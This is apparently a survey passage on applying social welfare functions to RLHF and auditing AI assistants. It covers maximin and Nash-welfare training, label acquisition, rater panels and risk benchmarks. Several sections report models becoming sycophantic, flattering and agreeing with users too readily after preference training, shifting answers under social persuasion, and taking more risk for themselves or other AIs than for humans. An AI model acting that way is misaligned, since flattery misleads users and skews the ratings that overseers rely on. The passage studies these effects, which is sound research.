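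A designer could ask people how to combine their views, but they may disagree about that too. Asking them how to resolve that disagreement can raise the same problem again, without end, though this matters less when there are few options. In the running example, suppose five people have a p of 1, 0.8, 0, −2 and minus infinity. Two of them favour policy 1, two favour policy 2 and one favours policy 3. In pairwise votes, policy 2 beats policy 1 by three to two and policy 3 by four to one. No value of p ranks policy 2 last, so it wins both votes unless a majority ranks one of the other policies first. This method doesn't require comparing how strongly people hold their moral views, but ignoring that strength is also a choice about aggregation.

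Voting works less well if people vote in their own interest. A and B make up two thirds of the users and do best under policy 1, so they could vote for a p of 1. A veil of ignorance would reduce that temptation if people can set aside what they know about themselves. Flanigan and Si suggest recording each person's priorities separately before combining them, so that people can see which priorities conflict and openly agree to a compromise. The designer still has to decide whom to ask and how many of them must agree.

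## Training an assistant to follow the chosen rule

A developer can apply a welfare function when training the policy, when choosing whose judgments to collect, or when the finished assistant talks to a user. The most direct option is the last stage of training, where ordinary RLHF maximises a single pooled score that ranks responses roughly by Borda count.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model to each group of annotators and train for whichever group has the lowest average reward:

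maximise: (lowest average reward of any group) − (1/β) × divergence from the starting model

The developer needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but not which group that person belongs to. After fixing the number of groups and starting with a rough reward model for each, the developer repeats two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable.
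2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of its own annotators.

Policy training begins once the assignments stop changing. At each step, the training program averages every group's reward over the current policy's responses, finds the lowest average, and adjusts the policy to raise it. In the running example, training from policy 1 would raise C's reward until the program reached policy 3, where any further change would lower C's reward. This is an ex ante rule because it compares averages over prompts and sampled responses. It can therefore allow an assistant that gives a group poor answers to medical questions, if its answers to that group's other questions are good enough to compensate.

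In the first test, the small language model GPT-2 continued film reviews. Of the simulated annotators, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model made the reviews positive but long, while maximin made them positive and short. This was an easy case, because one review can please both groups.

The second test used Tulu2-7B, a larger language model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. As the data became less balanced, a single reward model quickly became worse at capturing the smaller group's preferences.

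| Ratio of larger to smaller group | Accuracy for larger group | Accuracy for smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a ratio of only 2:1, the model already predicted the smaller group's choices slightly worse than a coin toss.

Chakraborty and colleagues then used GPT-4 to judge the trained assistants against the original Tulu2. By the smaller group's standards, assistants trained on 10:1 data won about 45% of comparisons, and those trained with maximin won between 56% and 60%. However, the maximin assistants seem to have learned from equal amounts of data from each group, so a fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on 1:1 data. Maximin's win rates were higher than that model's by 2 to 8 percentage points for one group and 1 to 2 for the other. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate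 has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of these gains could be due to chance.

Neither group lost anything in these tests, probably because their wishes were compatible. Maximin can still lower total utility, as in the running example, where it reduces the total from 19 to 16.5. A developer can measure this loss by training a second policy on the average of the same group rewards and comparing the totals. *MPO* (2025) also mentions two practical drawbacks: training becomes unstable when objectives compete, and fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation.

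The method also depends on finding the right groups. It sorted all the simulated users correctly after four rounds, but each user was following one of two written instructions. A developer might instead group real annotators by categories such as age or country. Suppose that members of C make up a third of every category. Every category then has the same average, so maximin over the categories selects policy 1, as the sum would, and C stays at 1. A sign of this problem is that average rewards barely differ between groups even though people within each group disagree. Separate reward models will then predict new choices no better than a pooled one.

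Even with the right groups, maximin can base its choice on a group that no policy can help much. Suppose there is also a group D, whose language the assistant handles so badly that its members get 0.6 under policy 1 and 0.5 under the other two. Maximin now selects policy 1, which leaves C at 1 instead of 5.5 so that D can gain 0.1. In the training log, D would be the lowest group at every step and its reward would hardly change. Comparing each group's shortfall from its own best policy would select policy 2 instead, but D's very low level would then not affect the choice.

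### When a group supplies little data

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with progressively smaller minorities. Maximin training brought the smaller group close to parity only when that group supplied at least about 20% of the data. With less, training can still raise the group's predicted reward, but the prediction no longer matches what its members want. The usual bound on a reward model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group that supplies 1% of the data has a bound about ten times as large as it would if it supplied all the data.

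Their remedy is to let the groups share part of the reward model. The model learns a small set of traits, such as correctness or brevity, from all the comparisons, and each group has its own weights on those traits. The smaller group's data is then needed only to determine that group's weights.

Mukherjee and colleagues mostly report how the smaller group fared, but maximin maximizes the score of whichever group scores lowest. The table gives the lower of the two groups' scores in some of their experiments. The last column is for a maximin policy trained on the true rewards, which no real developer would have.

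| Task and share of smaller group | Separate reward models | Shared traits | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 1% | 0.445 | 0.687 | 0.808 |
| Film reviews, 20% | 0.523 | 0.725 | 0.808 |
| Maths explanations, 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 0.415 |
| Maths explanations, 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.415 |
| Dialogue, 1% | −0.119 | −0.329 | 0.032 |

In these film reviews, the larger group wanted brevity, while the smaller one mainly wanted positive reviews and gave some weight to brevity. Sharing traits helped at every group size. In the maths task, both groups wanted correct answers, but the larger one wanted them short and the smaller one wanted step-by-step guidance. Sharing traits helped when the smaller group supplied 10% of the data or less, but did slightly worse than separate models at 15% and 20%. Results with separate models were also erratic. The smaller group scored 0.239 when it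 supplied 1% of the data and 0.137 when it supplied 5%.

The dialogue experiment shows why the smallest group and the worst-off group need to be identified separately. The larger group valued both harmlessness and helpfulness, while the smaller one valued only helpfulness. At 1%, sharing traits raised the smaller group's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the larger group's from −0.119 to −0.329. The result was worse by the maximin standard because the larger group was already worse off.

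Noise can also make the developer train for the wrong group. In the analysis by Mukherjee and colleagues, the amount of data sufficient to identify the worst-off group grows with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ measures how much the groups differ in the strength of their preferences. Halving Δ multiplies that amount by 16. A developer can check for this error by refitting the reward models on random subsets of the data and seeing whether the same group always comes out lowest.

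That analysis rests on the result that the lowest-reward group is the one whose own ideal policy would be the most spread out over different responses. Such a group has the flattest preferences, so maximin would train the assistant for the people who care least which response they get. But adding a constant to all of a group's rewards can make it the lowest without changing its ideal policy, so the result can hold only if something else fixes each group's zero point.

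### Using the same rewards for the sum or the product

Once each group has a reward model, the developer can combine them with any welfare function. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does this for the utilitarian sum, Nash welfare and maximin. It assumes that the developer knows which person or stakeholder group made each comparison.

In their opening example, responses X, Y and Z are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to half the population and 0, 0.5 and 1 to the other half. Pooled comparisons split evenly for every pair, so a single reward model scores all three alike and chance decides between them. With separate rewards, Nash welfare and maximin both select the compromise, Y. The sum is 1 for every response, so knowing the parties doesn't help a utilitarian here. (Zhong and colleagues consider only policies that give a fixed response to each prompt. An even lottery between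 X and Z would also give each party an expected 0.5.)

Their method first estimates each party's rewards, again using shared traits, and calculates a margin of error. It then scores every policy by the welfare function at the least favourable rewards within those margins. This pessimism stops a policy from looking good merely because the data say little about it. For all three welfare functions, the finished policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

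C × √((r² + d × r² × log(d) / M + log(M/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons per party, M the number of parties, d the number of features and r the number of shared traits. C measures how well the data cover the best policy, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With 1,000 features, three traits and 1,000 parties, the first two terms add up to about 71. Without sharing, a term of about 1,000 would replace them.

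The r² term doesn't shrink as parties are added, because each party has to supply enough data to determine its own weights. Mukherjee and colleagues derive a bound for shared traits that depends only on the total amount of data. Taken literally, that bound would apply even to a group that had made no comparisons, so Zhong and colleagues' bound is more believable.

Because the bound is shared, a developer has no statistical reason to prefer the sum. But the margins can change which group counts as worst off. Suppose group A in the running example supplied so few comparisons that the developer had to subtract 4 from A's utility under every policy, but nothing from the other groups' utilities. A would then look worst off under policies 2 and 3, and maximin would select policy 2 instead of policy 3.

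The result can also depend on where each reward scale places zero. Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to everybody's rewards to keep them positive, which makes Nash welfare less averse to inequality. A shared constant doesn't affect maximin, but separately trained reward models may have different constants, and those can determine which group looks worst off. A developer could set each group's reward for the starting model's responses to zero, so that the rule compares gains from training, and then check whether other reasonable zero points change the result.

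Zhong and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from 24 parties in three clusters, where half the parties made twice as many comparisons as the rest. A pooled reward model stayed well below the highest Nash welfare no matter how much data it had. Weighting the parties equally in the pool didn't fix this, but keeping them separate did. The policy trained for Nash welfare also beat the pooled one on both total and minimum utility. The simulation assumed that parties answered honestly, and Zhong and colleagues cite later work showing that parties can gain from misreporting under such procedures.

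### Matching responses to shares of support

If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, Nash learning from human feedback always gives the first, and so does RLHF without its penalty for drifting from the starting model. A shift of two percentage points would completely reverse the assistant's behaviour. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a proportional standard, under which the assistant gives each response with a probability of at least α times the share of people who like it best. When α is 1, each response's probability equals that share.

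Comparisons alone can't guarantee an exact match. In the running example, A and B rank the policies 1, 2, 3, and C ranks them 3, 2, 1. Three equal groups that ranked them 1, 2, 3, then 1, 3, 2, and then 2, 3, 1 would produce the same win rates, but a third of first choices would go to policy 2 instead of policy 3. Kim and colleagues therefore use the comparisons, without group labels, to work out which shares are possible, and choose a policy close to that range. This guarantees a weaker form of proportionality and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting, so that only a group containing everybody could be sure of getting its favourite every time.

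Proportionality gives a minority some of what it wants, but it isn't a compromise between total utility and equality. An exactly proportional assistant would use policy 1 for two thirds of responses and policy 3 for the other third, giving A and B an expected utility of about 7.83 each and C 2.5. Using policy 1 for 62.5% of responses and policy 2 for the rest would raise A and B to about 7.88 each and leave C at 2.5. The second mix is therefore better under any welfare function that increases with each person's expected utility.

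The loss arises because policy 2 is nobody's first choice and, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the standard considers only first choices. Their method has a setting that shifts probability towards a response that wins every majority vote, but here that response is policy 1, so using the setting would hurt C. Proportional training is better suited to a developer who wants the assistant's answers to mirror the spread of opinion than to one who wants to protect people from bad results.

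### Deciding whose judgments to collect

A developer can also improve a group's rewards by collecting more judgments from its members. Human labels are expensive, so some developers have AI models predict people's preferences from their profiles. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, which uses a welfare function to decide where human labels should replace predictions.

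Each person has the same number of comparisons, m, and the AI model assigns a probability to each choice. A prediction's error is its squared distance from the person's actual choice. If the model gives a response a probability of 0.8, the error is 0.04 if the person chooses it and 0.64 if they don't. A human label has no error. A person's "utility" U is 1 minus their average error, so it measures the accuracy of the labels about them, not their welfare.

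The objective is a weighted sum over people:

maximise: sum of w × (U + 0.5)^p / p

When p is 0, a logarithm replaces the power. (The paper writes ρ for p.) The weight w lets the developer give priority to a designated group. One more human label adds approximately

(expected error removed / m) × w × (U + 0.5)^(p − 1)

The last factor gives more weight to people whose preferences the current labels describe badly. When p is −5, a label for a person at 0.75 counts about twice as much as an equally informative label for a person at 0.9, which has the same effect as doubling w. Without the added 0.5, the first label would count three times as much.

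The error is unknown before the label is bought, so the method estimates it from the predictions of other AI models. If the first model gives a response a probability of 0.8 and the others average 0.4, the expected error is 0.40. If the others also average 0.8, the expected error is 0.16. The method buys the label with the largest estimated gain, updates that person's utility and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best set of labels for the estimated objective.

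The estimate fails when all the models make the same mistake about a person. If they all predict 0.8 and the person would never choose that response, the real error is 0.64 but the estimate is still 0.16. The method may then skip the people it should ask. A developer could detect this by buying some labels at random from each group and comparing the actual errors with the estimates.

Ding and colleagues tested two settings on four collections of simulated people, with human labels for 20% of the comparisons. One setting weighted everyone equally and used p = 1. The other doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of people and used p = −5. Compared with the first setting, the second raised label accuracy for the chosen tenth by 3.7 to 4.1 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points. It also lowered accuracy for the worst-served tenth in three of the four collections,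 because labels went to the chosen people instead. With equal weights, lowering p from 1 to −5 raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth by at most 0.3 points.

For their main result, Ding and colleagues trained models on these labels and measured how accurately they predicted people's choices in new comparisons. The baselines were a model trained only on AI predictions and one trained only on true labels. Under the second setting, buying 20% of the labels closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average accuracy between the baselines, while the best rival method closed 50% to 59%. The two methods differed by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, so the whole gap was probably a point or two.

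The choice of welfare function had even less effect on the trained model, and it mattered less than choosing informative labels. Across four settings in two collections, no accuracy measure for people in the training data varied by more than 0.13 points.

These figures don't measure whether anybody received better answers. The "human" labels came from a synthetic dataset, and the model saw each person's profile, so it never had to choose between conflicting preferences. A developer could know exactly what C wants and still train the assistant to follow policy 1. A small separate test came closer to measuring the answers themselves, although its 13 human raters ranked responses by how well they suited the simulated people, not real users. The method's average rank was 2.30, against 2.31 for training on all the true labels and 2.75 for buying labels at random.

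### Asking the user before answering

An assistant that doesn't know what a user wants can ask. In the model by Park and colleagues, where users of two opposite types want different features, a user's utility is

utility = features − questions − wrong guesses

so answering a question costs as much as receiving one wrong feature. Suppose that an answer has six features, 90% of users belong to the typical group, and everybody's preferences match their type exactly. A single question then reveals everything the assistant needs to know.

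| | Typical user | Atypical user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| One question | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under the utilitarian sum, the assistant should not ask the question, because nine typical users lose 1 each for every atypical user who gains 5. It should ask under Nash welfare, maximin, or a power mean with p below about 0.58. It should also ask under the utilitarian sum if more than a sixth of users are atypical, or if the answer has more than ten features.

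More inequality aversion doesn't always make the assistant ask more questions. Suppose each preference has a 10% chance of departing from the user's type. Whether or not the assistant asks a question, a few users will disagree with every guess and end up with a utility of 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, the rule depends only on how many such users there are. Without a question, the assistant can mix the two types' tastes so that only about 7 users in 10,000 disagree with all six guesses. After one question it has five guesses left, and even with the best mixture, about 15 in 10,000 disagree with all of them. An extremely egalitarian designer would therefore have the assistant skip the question. Mixing tastes would also reduce average utility to 3.6 or less, compared with 4.9 when the assistant guesses the typical user's tastes.

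This reversal depends on each question reducing a user's utility by a large amount. Park and colleagues also used the preferences of 5,000 people for ten kinds of sushi, with each question reducing utility by 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess. The best number of questions was four under the utilitarian sum, nine when p was −4 and ten when p was −9. Asking about all ten kinds gives everyone a utility of 7, so no user is near zero.

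In the running example, the assistant could ask whether the user wants every term explained, then follow policy 3 for those who say yes and policy 1 for the rest. If answering lowers each person's utility by c, asking is better under the utilitarian sum when c is below 1.5, and under Nash welfare when c is below about 1.9. It is never better under maximin, because policy 3 already gives C 5.5 without a question. The calculation assumes the same loss for everyone, but people who struggle with technical language may also struggle with a question about it, so a developer should check how often each group skips or misunderstands the question.

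## Testing whether the finished system makes the intended trade-off

A training log records how highly the reward models scored an assistant's responses. People may get less from the finished assistant than those scores suggest, because training favours responses that the reward models overrate, so an audit has to establish what people actually get. Before anyone sees the results, the developer should write down the welfare function, the value of p, the groups to compare and the period that counts as one outcome, so that the auditor has something to test against.

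### Carrying out the audit

The auditor should start by measuring utilities for people whose judgments were not used in training. *PEBS* (2026) trained a pooled reward model on data from 1,113 participants in PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, and tested it on 278 others. The model picked the response they preferred 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An auditor who used that model to score an assistant would misjudge more than a third of comparisons, and perhaps most of those errors would be in one group. It is safer to have new people use the assistant and judge its answers themselves.

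A random sample can easily miss a small group. If C makes up 1% of users, a sample of 278 people will contain about three members of C on average and has a 6% chance of containing none. The auditor should therefore recruit extra people from small groups, then weight each group's results by its true share when calculating figures for the whole population.

The results should cover the whole distribution, including at least the mean, the average for the lowest tenth of people, and an Atkinson index. A guarantee of low distortion cannot replace these measurements, because it concerns only total utility. An improved average is not enough either. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that common but weak preferences can outweigh rare but strong ones in training, so the average can rise while a small group loses.

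A measure of inequality can also mislead when reported alone. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) examines language models that answer on behalf of particular demographic groups. After preference training, every group's answers matched its views better, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened on every demographic dimension. Any power mean of the groups' scores would rise, because every group's score rose. An auditor who reported only the gap would make the models look worse after training.

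Noise makes the lowest tenth look worse off than it is, just as it does with the lowest group under maximin. The auditor can avoid this by using half of each person's judgments to identify the lowest tenth and the other half to measure how those people fare.

Ex ante and ex post welfare need separate calculations. For each request, people should judge several responses that the assistant generated independently. For the ex ante figure, the auditor averages each person's utilities and then applies the welfare function. For the ex post figure, the auditor draws one response per person, applies the welfare function to the resulting utilities, and averages over many such draws. An audit should state which figure it reports, as Park and colleagues do in specifying that their welfare figures are ex post. Inconsistent ratings will look like inequality in the ex post figure, so showing some people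 the same response twice helps measure how much their ratings vary.

Finally, the auditor should rank the candidate systems again using other values of p, other utility scales and other ways of dividing people into groups. If the ranking changes, they should identify which assumption caused the change.

### A sample report

Suppose a developer intended to maximise Nash welfare, and an auditor tests the three policies in the running example and finds a fault in policy 2. Each conversation independently has a one-in-five chance that the assistant leaves out the plain-language answer that C relies on. Members of C get a utility of 6 with the answer and 1 without it, so their average is still 5. A and B get 6 either way.

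| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility of A, B and C | 9, 9, 1 | 6, 6, 5 | 5.5, 5.5, 5.5 |
| Mean | 6.33 | 5.67 | 5.5 |
| Lowest tenth, by people's averages | 1 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Lowest tenth, by single conversations | 1 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Atkinson index (ε = 1), by people's averages | 32% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Atkinson index (ε = 1), by single conversations | 32% | 6% | 0% |
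| Ex ante welfare (geometric mean) | 4.33 | 5.65 | 5.5 |
| Ex post welfare (geometric mean) | 4.33 | 5.32 | 5.5 |

Policy 2 ranks first ex ante, but policy 3 ranks first ex post. The fault affects only one conversation in 15, and an audit that recorded only group averages would have missed it. The second table shows how far the ranking depends on other assumptions.

| Assumption varied | Result |
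|---|---|
| p, with ex ante welfare | Policy 1 above 0.6, policy 2 from −6.6 to 0.6, policy 3 below −6.6 |
| p, with ex post welfare | Policy 1 above 0.55, policy 2 from 0.4 to 0.55, policy 3 below 0.4 |
| C's utilities multiplied by any factor | No change under Nash welfare |
| The same constant added to everyone's utility | Policy 1 ranks first under ex ante Nash welfare if the constant is above about 6.3 |
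| Age groups instead of A, B and C, with C spread evenly across ages | Policy 1 ranks first at every p, because every age group has the same average |

If the developer cares about the result of each conversation, it should fix the fault or release policy 3. If people use the assistant often and good answers make up for bad ones, the ex ante figures are the better guide, and policy 2 is acceptable as it is. For medical questions, it is doubtful that good answers make up for bad ones.

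### How the choice of raters changes who is well served

The developer also has to decide whose ratings to use when choosing between systems. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models about subjects of their choice. Participants rated up to four models' answers to their opening message on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

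The researchers then drew panels of participants at random and had each panel select the model its members rated highest on average. Some panels were representative of the country's population and had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members. Others had 100 members who were all men, all white, or all aged 45 or over. The researchers calculated how well each chosen model would suit the whole population and groups such as women and non-binary people, or people who were not white.

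Smaller panels were more likely to select a model with low average welfare. In the US sample, all-male panels served the whole population worse than representative panels of the same size. All-white panels seemed to choose models with higher average welfare for the whole population than representative panels did, so a developer who looked only at the mean would have preferred them, even though non-white people were worse off.

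No model suited everyone. Even the most popular one in the US sample was people's favourite only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others, compared with 25% by chance. Kirk and colleagues note that ratings are hard to compare between people. Counting favourites avoids that problem but ignores how strongly people preferred them. The panels also chose between finished models, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model on each panel's feedback.

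In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained three versions of a model on ratings from PRISM. The first used only a panel of 145 raters, chosen by lottery to match US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. The second used all the raters but weighted each by their chance of being selected for the panel, and the third used all of them without weights. The researchers judged the models against 75 principles from an earlier project with a representative panel of Americans. The panel version ranked first, and the weighted version ranked above the unweighted one, under all six methods the researchers used to combine the comparisons.

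These results support choosing raters carefully, but they don't show that a single panel is better than weighting. The weighted objective equals the panel objective averaged over all possible panels, so the panel's lead may depend on which 145 people the lottery picked. The test also favours the aim of the training, because the panel and the principles were both meant to represent Americans. A model could follow those principles more closely without serving each group better.

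### Simulated users and flattering answers

Recruiting people is expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the users instead. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared the two approaches. They invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to try four models without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model;
- a Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt;
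- a version trained on everyone's PRISM ratings;
- a version that was also trained to adapt to each participant.

On a 100-point scale, participants rated the version trained on pooled ratings 4.3 points above the ordinary model, and the individually adapted version only 1.5 points above the pooled version. Personalisation brings a much larger gain in the running example, where the groups need very different answers.

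The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real users, and the two sets of estimated model strengths had a correlation of 0.98. But a simulated user chose the same favourite as the person it represented only 32% of the time, against 25% by chance. This rose to only 40% when the simulated user read that person's actual conversations. For comparison, people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

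An audit with simulated users could therefore estimate the mean correctly but fail to identify the people who do badly. The simulated users were also far more alike than the real ones, so an Atkinson index based on their answers would probably be too low.

Real people's ratings also have faults. In the same experiment, every additional 100 characters in a model's first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. The versions trained on PRISM ratings wrote longer answers and were more sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. Even after the researchers controlled for length, an extra point of sycophancy on a 10-point scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher.

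Training on preferences teaches a model to produce whatever people rate highly, including flattery, and an audit that treats ratings as utilities will also score flattery highly. In the health example, a better test would check whether members of C can state the correct dose after reading the answer, or whether they have followed the advice correctly a week later.

Using several measures also shows how much the results depend on the choice of measure. Participants' ratings and the amounts they said they would pay indicated the same favourite 72% of the time. Their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first, agreed with their stated preferences only 30% to 39% of the time. Measuring preferences by willingness to pay also gives more influence to people with more money.

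### Tracing whose feedback moved the model

When an audit finds that a group does badly, the developer will want to know whose feedback was responsible. An *influence function* estimates how a fitted model would change if one piece of data were given slightly more weight. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes how to find biased labels this way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to trace how each person's feedback affects everyone's welfare.

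They describe each choice between two responses by a list of differences in their features, α. Person n has a list of weights on those features, θₙ, so their gain from getting the first response instead of the second is the weighted total α·θₙ. The model's *impact* is

ψ = average over all choices of α × (probability that the model gives the first response − ½)

Person n's welfare, compared with tossing a coin for every response, is then θₙ·ψ. If ψ₋ₙ is the impact of a model trained without person n, the effect of n's feedback on person m is

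θₘ·(ψ − ψ₋ₙ)

In the running example, suppose the assistant only has to choose between answers in the style of policies 1 and 2, and gives each as often as labellers choose it. With everyone's feedback, it gives the policy 1 answer 64% of the time. Without C's feedback, it would give that answer 95% of the time. C's feedback lowers A's and B's utility by about 0.93 each and raises C's by about 1.25, so total utility falls by 0.62. A's feedback raises A's and B's utility by about 0.47 each and lowers C's by 0.62.

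A utilitarian might conclude that C's feedback should count for less, while someone concerned about the worst-off would want it to count for more. The method shows who gains and who loses from a person's feedback, but the developer still needs a welfare function to decide whether the effect is good.

A second version of the method estimates how total welfare would change if one person's answer to one question had slightly more weight. This effect equals the difference between the person's choice probability and the model's, multiplied by how sensitive total welfare is to that question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under ordinary RLHF these effects average to zero across the training data. If the weights maximised total welfare, every individual effect would be zero. The developer could therefore raise the total by giving slightly more weight to any answer with a positive effect.

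They applied their framework to 2,387 people's judgments of language models' responses. Some people did worse than they would have with a coin toss, both under ordinary RLHF and under the policy with the largest total welfare. Setting a minimum for each person's welfare removed the worst losses but lowered mean welfare, and a few people accounted for most of that decrease.

However, estimates of one person's effect on another are often unreliable. The researchers split each person's answers into two random halves and estimated the effects from each half. The two sets had a correlation of 0.90 for choices about kidney allocation, where people answered about 480 questions each. The correlation was 0.39 for the language-model responses, with about 57 answers per person, and 0.08 for a set of trolley problems. An auditor with a typical preference dataset shouldn't use such estimates to blame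 individuals. Estimates for whole groups are probably more reliable, because some errors cancel out.

The method also assumes that a fixed set of features captures what people care about. The analysis of language models used 15 features to model people's preferences and did not retrain a chatbot. The results are exact only if training adjusts the weights on fixed features and nothing else in the model.

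### Testing the trade-off a model makes itself

Some assistants advise on how to divide resources between people, and may soon make many such decisions themselves. An auditor can test what trade-off a model makes in these cases, but the result won't show how well the model serves its own users. For example, a model could recommend a very egalitarian health budget in language that C can't follow.

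In *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026) show a model pairs of outcomes that harm several groups to different degrees. They assume the model prefers the outcome with the lower weighted power mean of harms, where each group's weight is known. Because these are harms, the exponent p runs from 1, where only the weighted total matters, to infinity, where only the largest harm matters. These values can't be compared directly with values of p for utilities.

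The method uses binary search to find p. For example, the auditor might ask whether it is better for one of two equally large groups to suffer a harm of 1 and the other none, or for both to suffer 0.6. If the model picks the first outcome, its p is below about 1.36; otherwise it is higher. Each further question divides the remaining range until the estimate is precise enough. Becquey and colleagues needed at most 10 questions on average and never more than 25.

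The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, running 100 searches from each end of the range. In a disaster relief scenario, all four models came out as roughly utilitarian when the search began at p = 1, but tended to come out as more egalitarian when it began at infinity. The researchers suggest the models may have been sycophantic, treating the early questions as a hint about what the user wanted to hear.

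This result casts doubt on any claim that a model "has" a particular p. A binary search always produces a number, even for a model with no stable trade-off, because none of its questions can produce an answer that contradicts an earlier one. The auditor should search from both ends and check the estimates against new dilemmas. If the two searches give different estimates, the auditor should report the whole range, which may be too wide to predict the model's choices. People are not perfectly consistent either, and no single power mean fitted the median answers in the UK survey of life satisfaction.

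*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) found similar instability when language models allocated resources. The models leaned strongly towards maximising total utility, which often produced severe inequality, but social persuasion easily changed their allocations. Both studies used models that are now at least a year old, so a developer should repeat the tests on its own system.

### The attitude to risk that newer models apply

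Tests that offer gambles to 2026 models give some idea of whether newer models are more consistent. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a certain amount, which they varied from 5 to 15 tokens to find each model's certainty equivalent. Because the certain amount rose in steps of one, a risk-neutral model scores about 9.5.

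OpenAI's newer models were less cautious. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, while GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 reached 9.49, almost exactly the risk-neutral figure. Their answers also depended less on the order and format of the options. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly just calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is worded. If so, they may answer consistently about gambles without treating inequality consistently.

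Claude Opus 5 was an exception. Presenting the certain amounts together rather than separately changed its certainty equivalent by about 1.5 tokens but made no difference to the other three leading models in that test. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 more stable than the others, but the paper measures variation, so Opus 5's higher figures mean it was less stable.) Opus 5 was also strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, while most of the other models were close to risk-neutral in nearly all of them.

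Some models' risk tolerance varied with who would benefit. Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 7.98 when choosing for a human, 9.10 for itself and 9.48 for another AI system. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had 7.76 for a human and 9.60 for itself. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed almost no difference. A risk-neutral assistant acting for a cautious person will accept gambles that the person would refuse, so the auditor should compare the model's choices with those of the people it serves.

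Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 also became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. When the gamble's expected value increased from $10 to $10 million, the share of it that Sonnet 5 would give up for a certain payout grew from about 10% to 24%, and the share GPT-5.6 would give up grew from zero to about 8%. An audit that uses only small stakes may therefore not predict how a model handles large ones.

Because each gamble had a single beneficiary, the benchmark can't separate caution from a concern for equality. The earlier options L (lottery), M (moving together) and S (safe) could separate them. A model that only maximises the expected total is indifferent between L and M and ranks both above S. Choosing M over L shows a concern for equality in the results, and choosing S over M shows caution about a risk everyone shares. The auditor should present both choices several times, varying the order of the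 options and using stakes similar to those the system will face in use.
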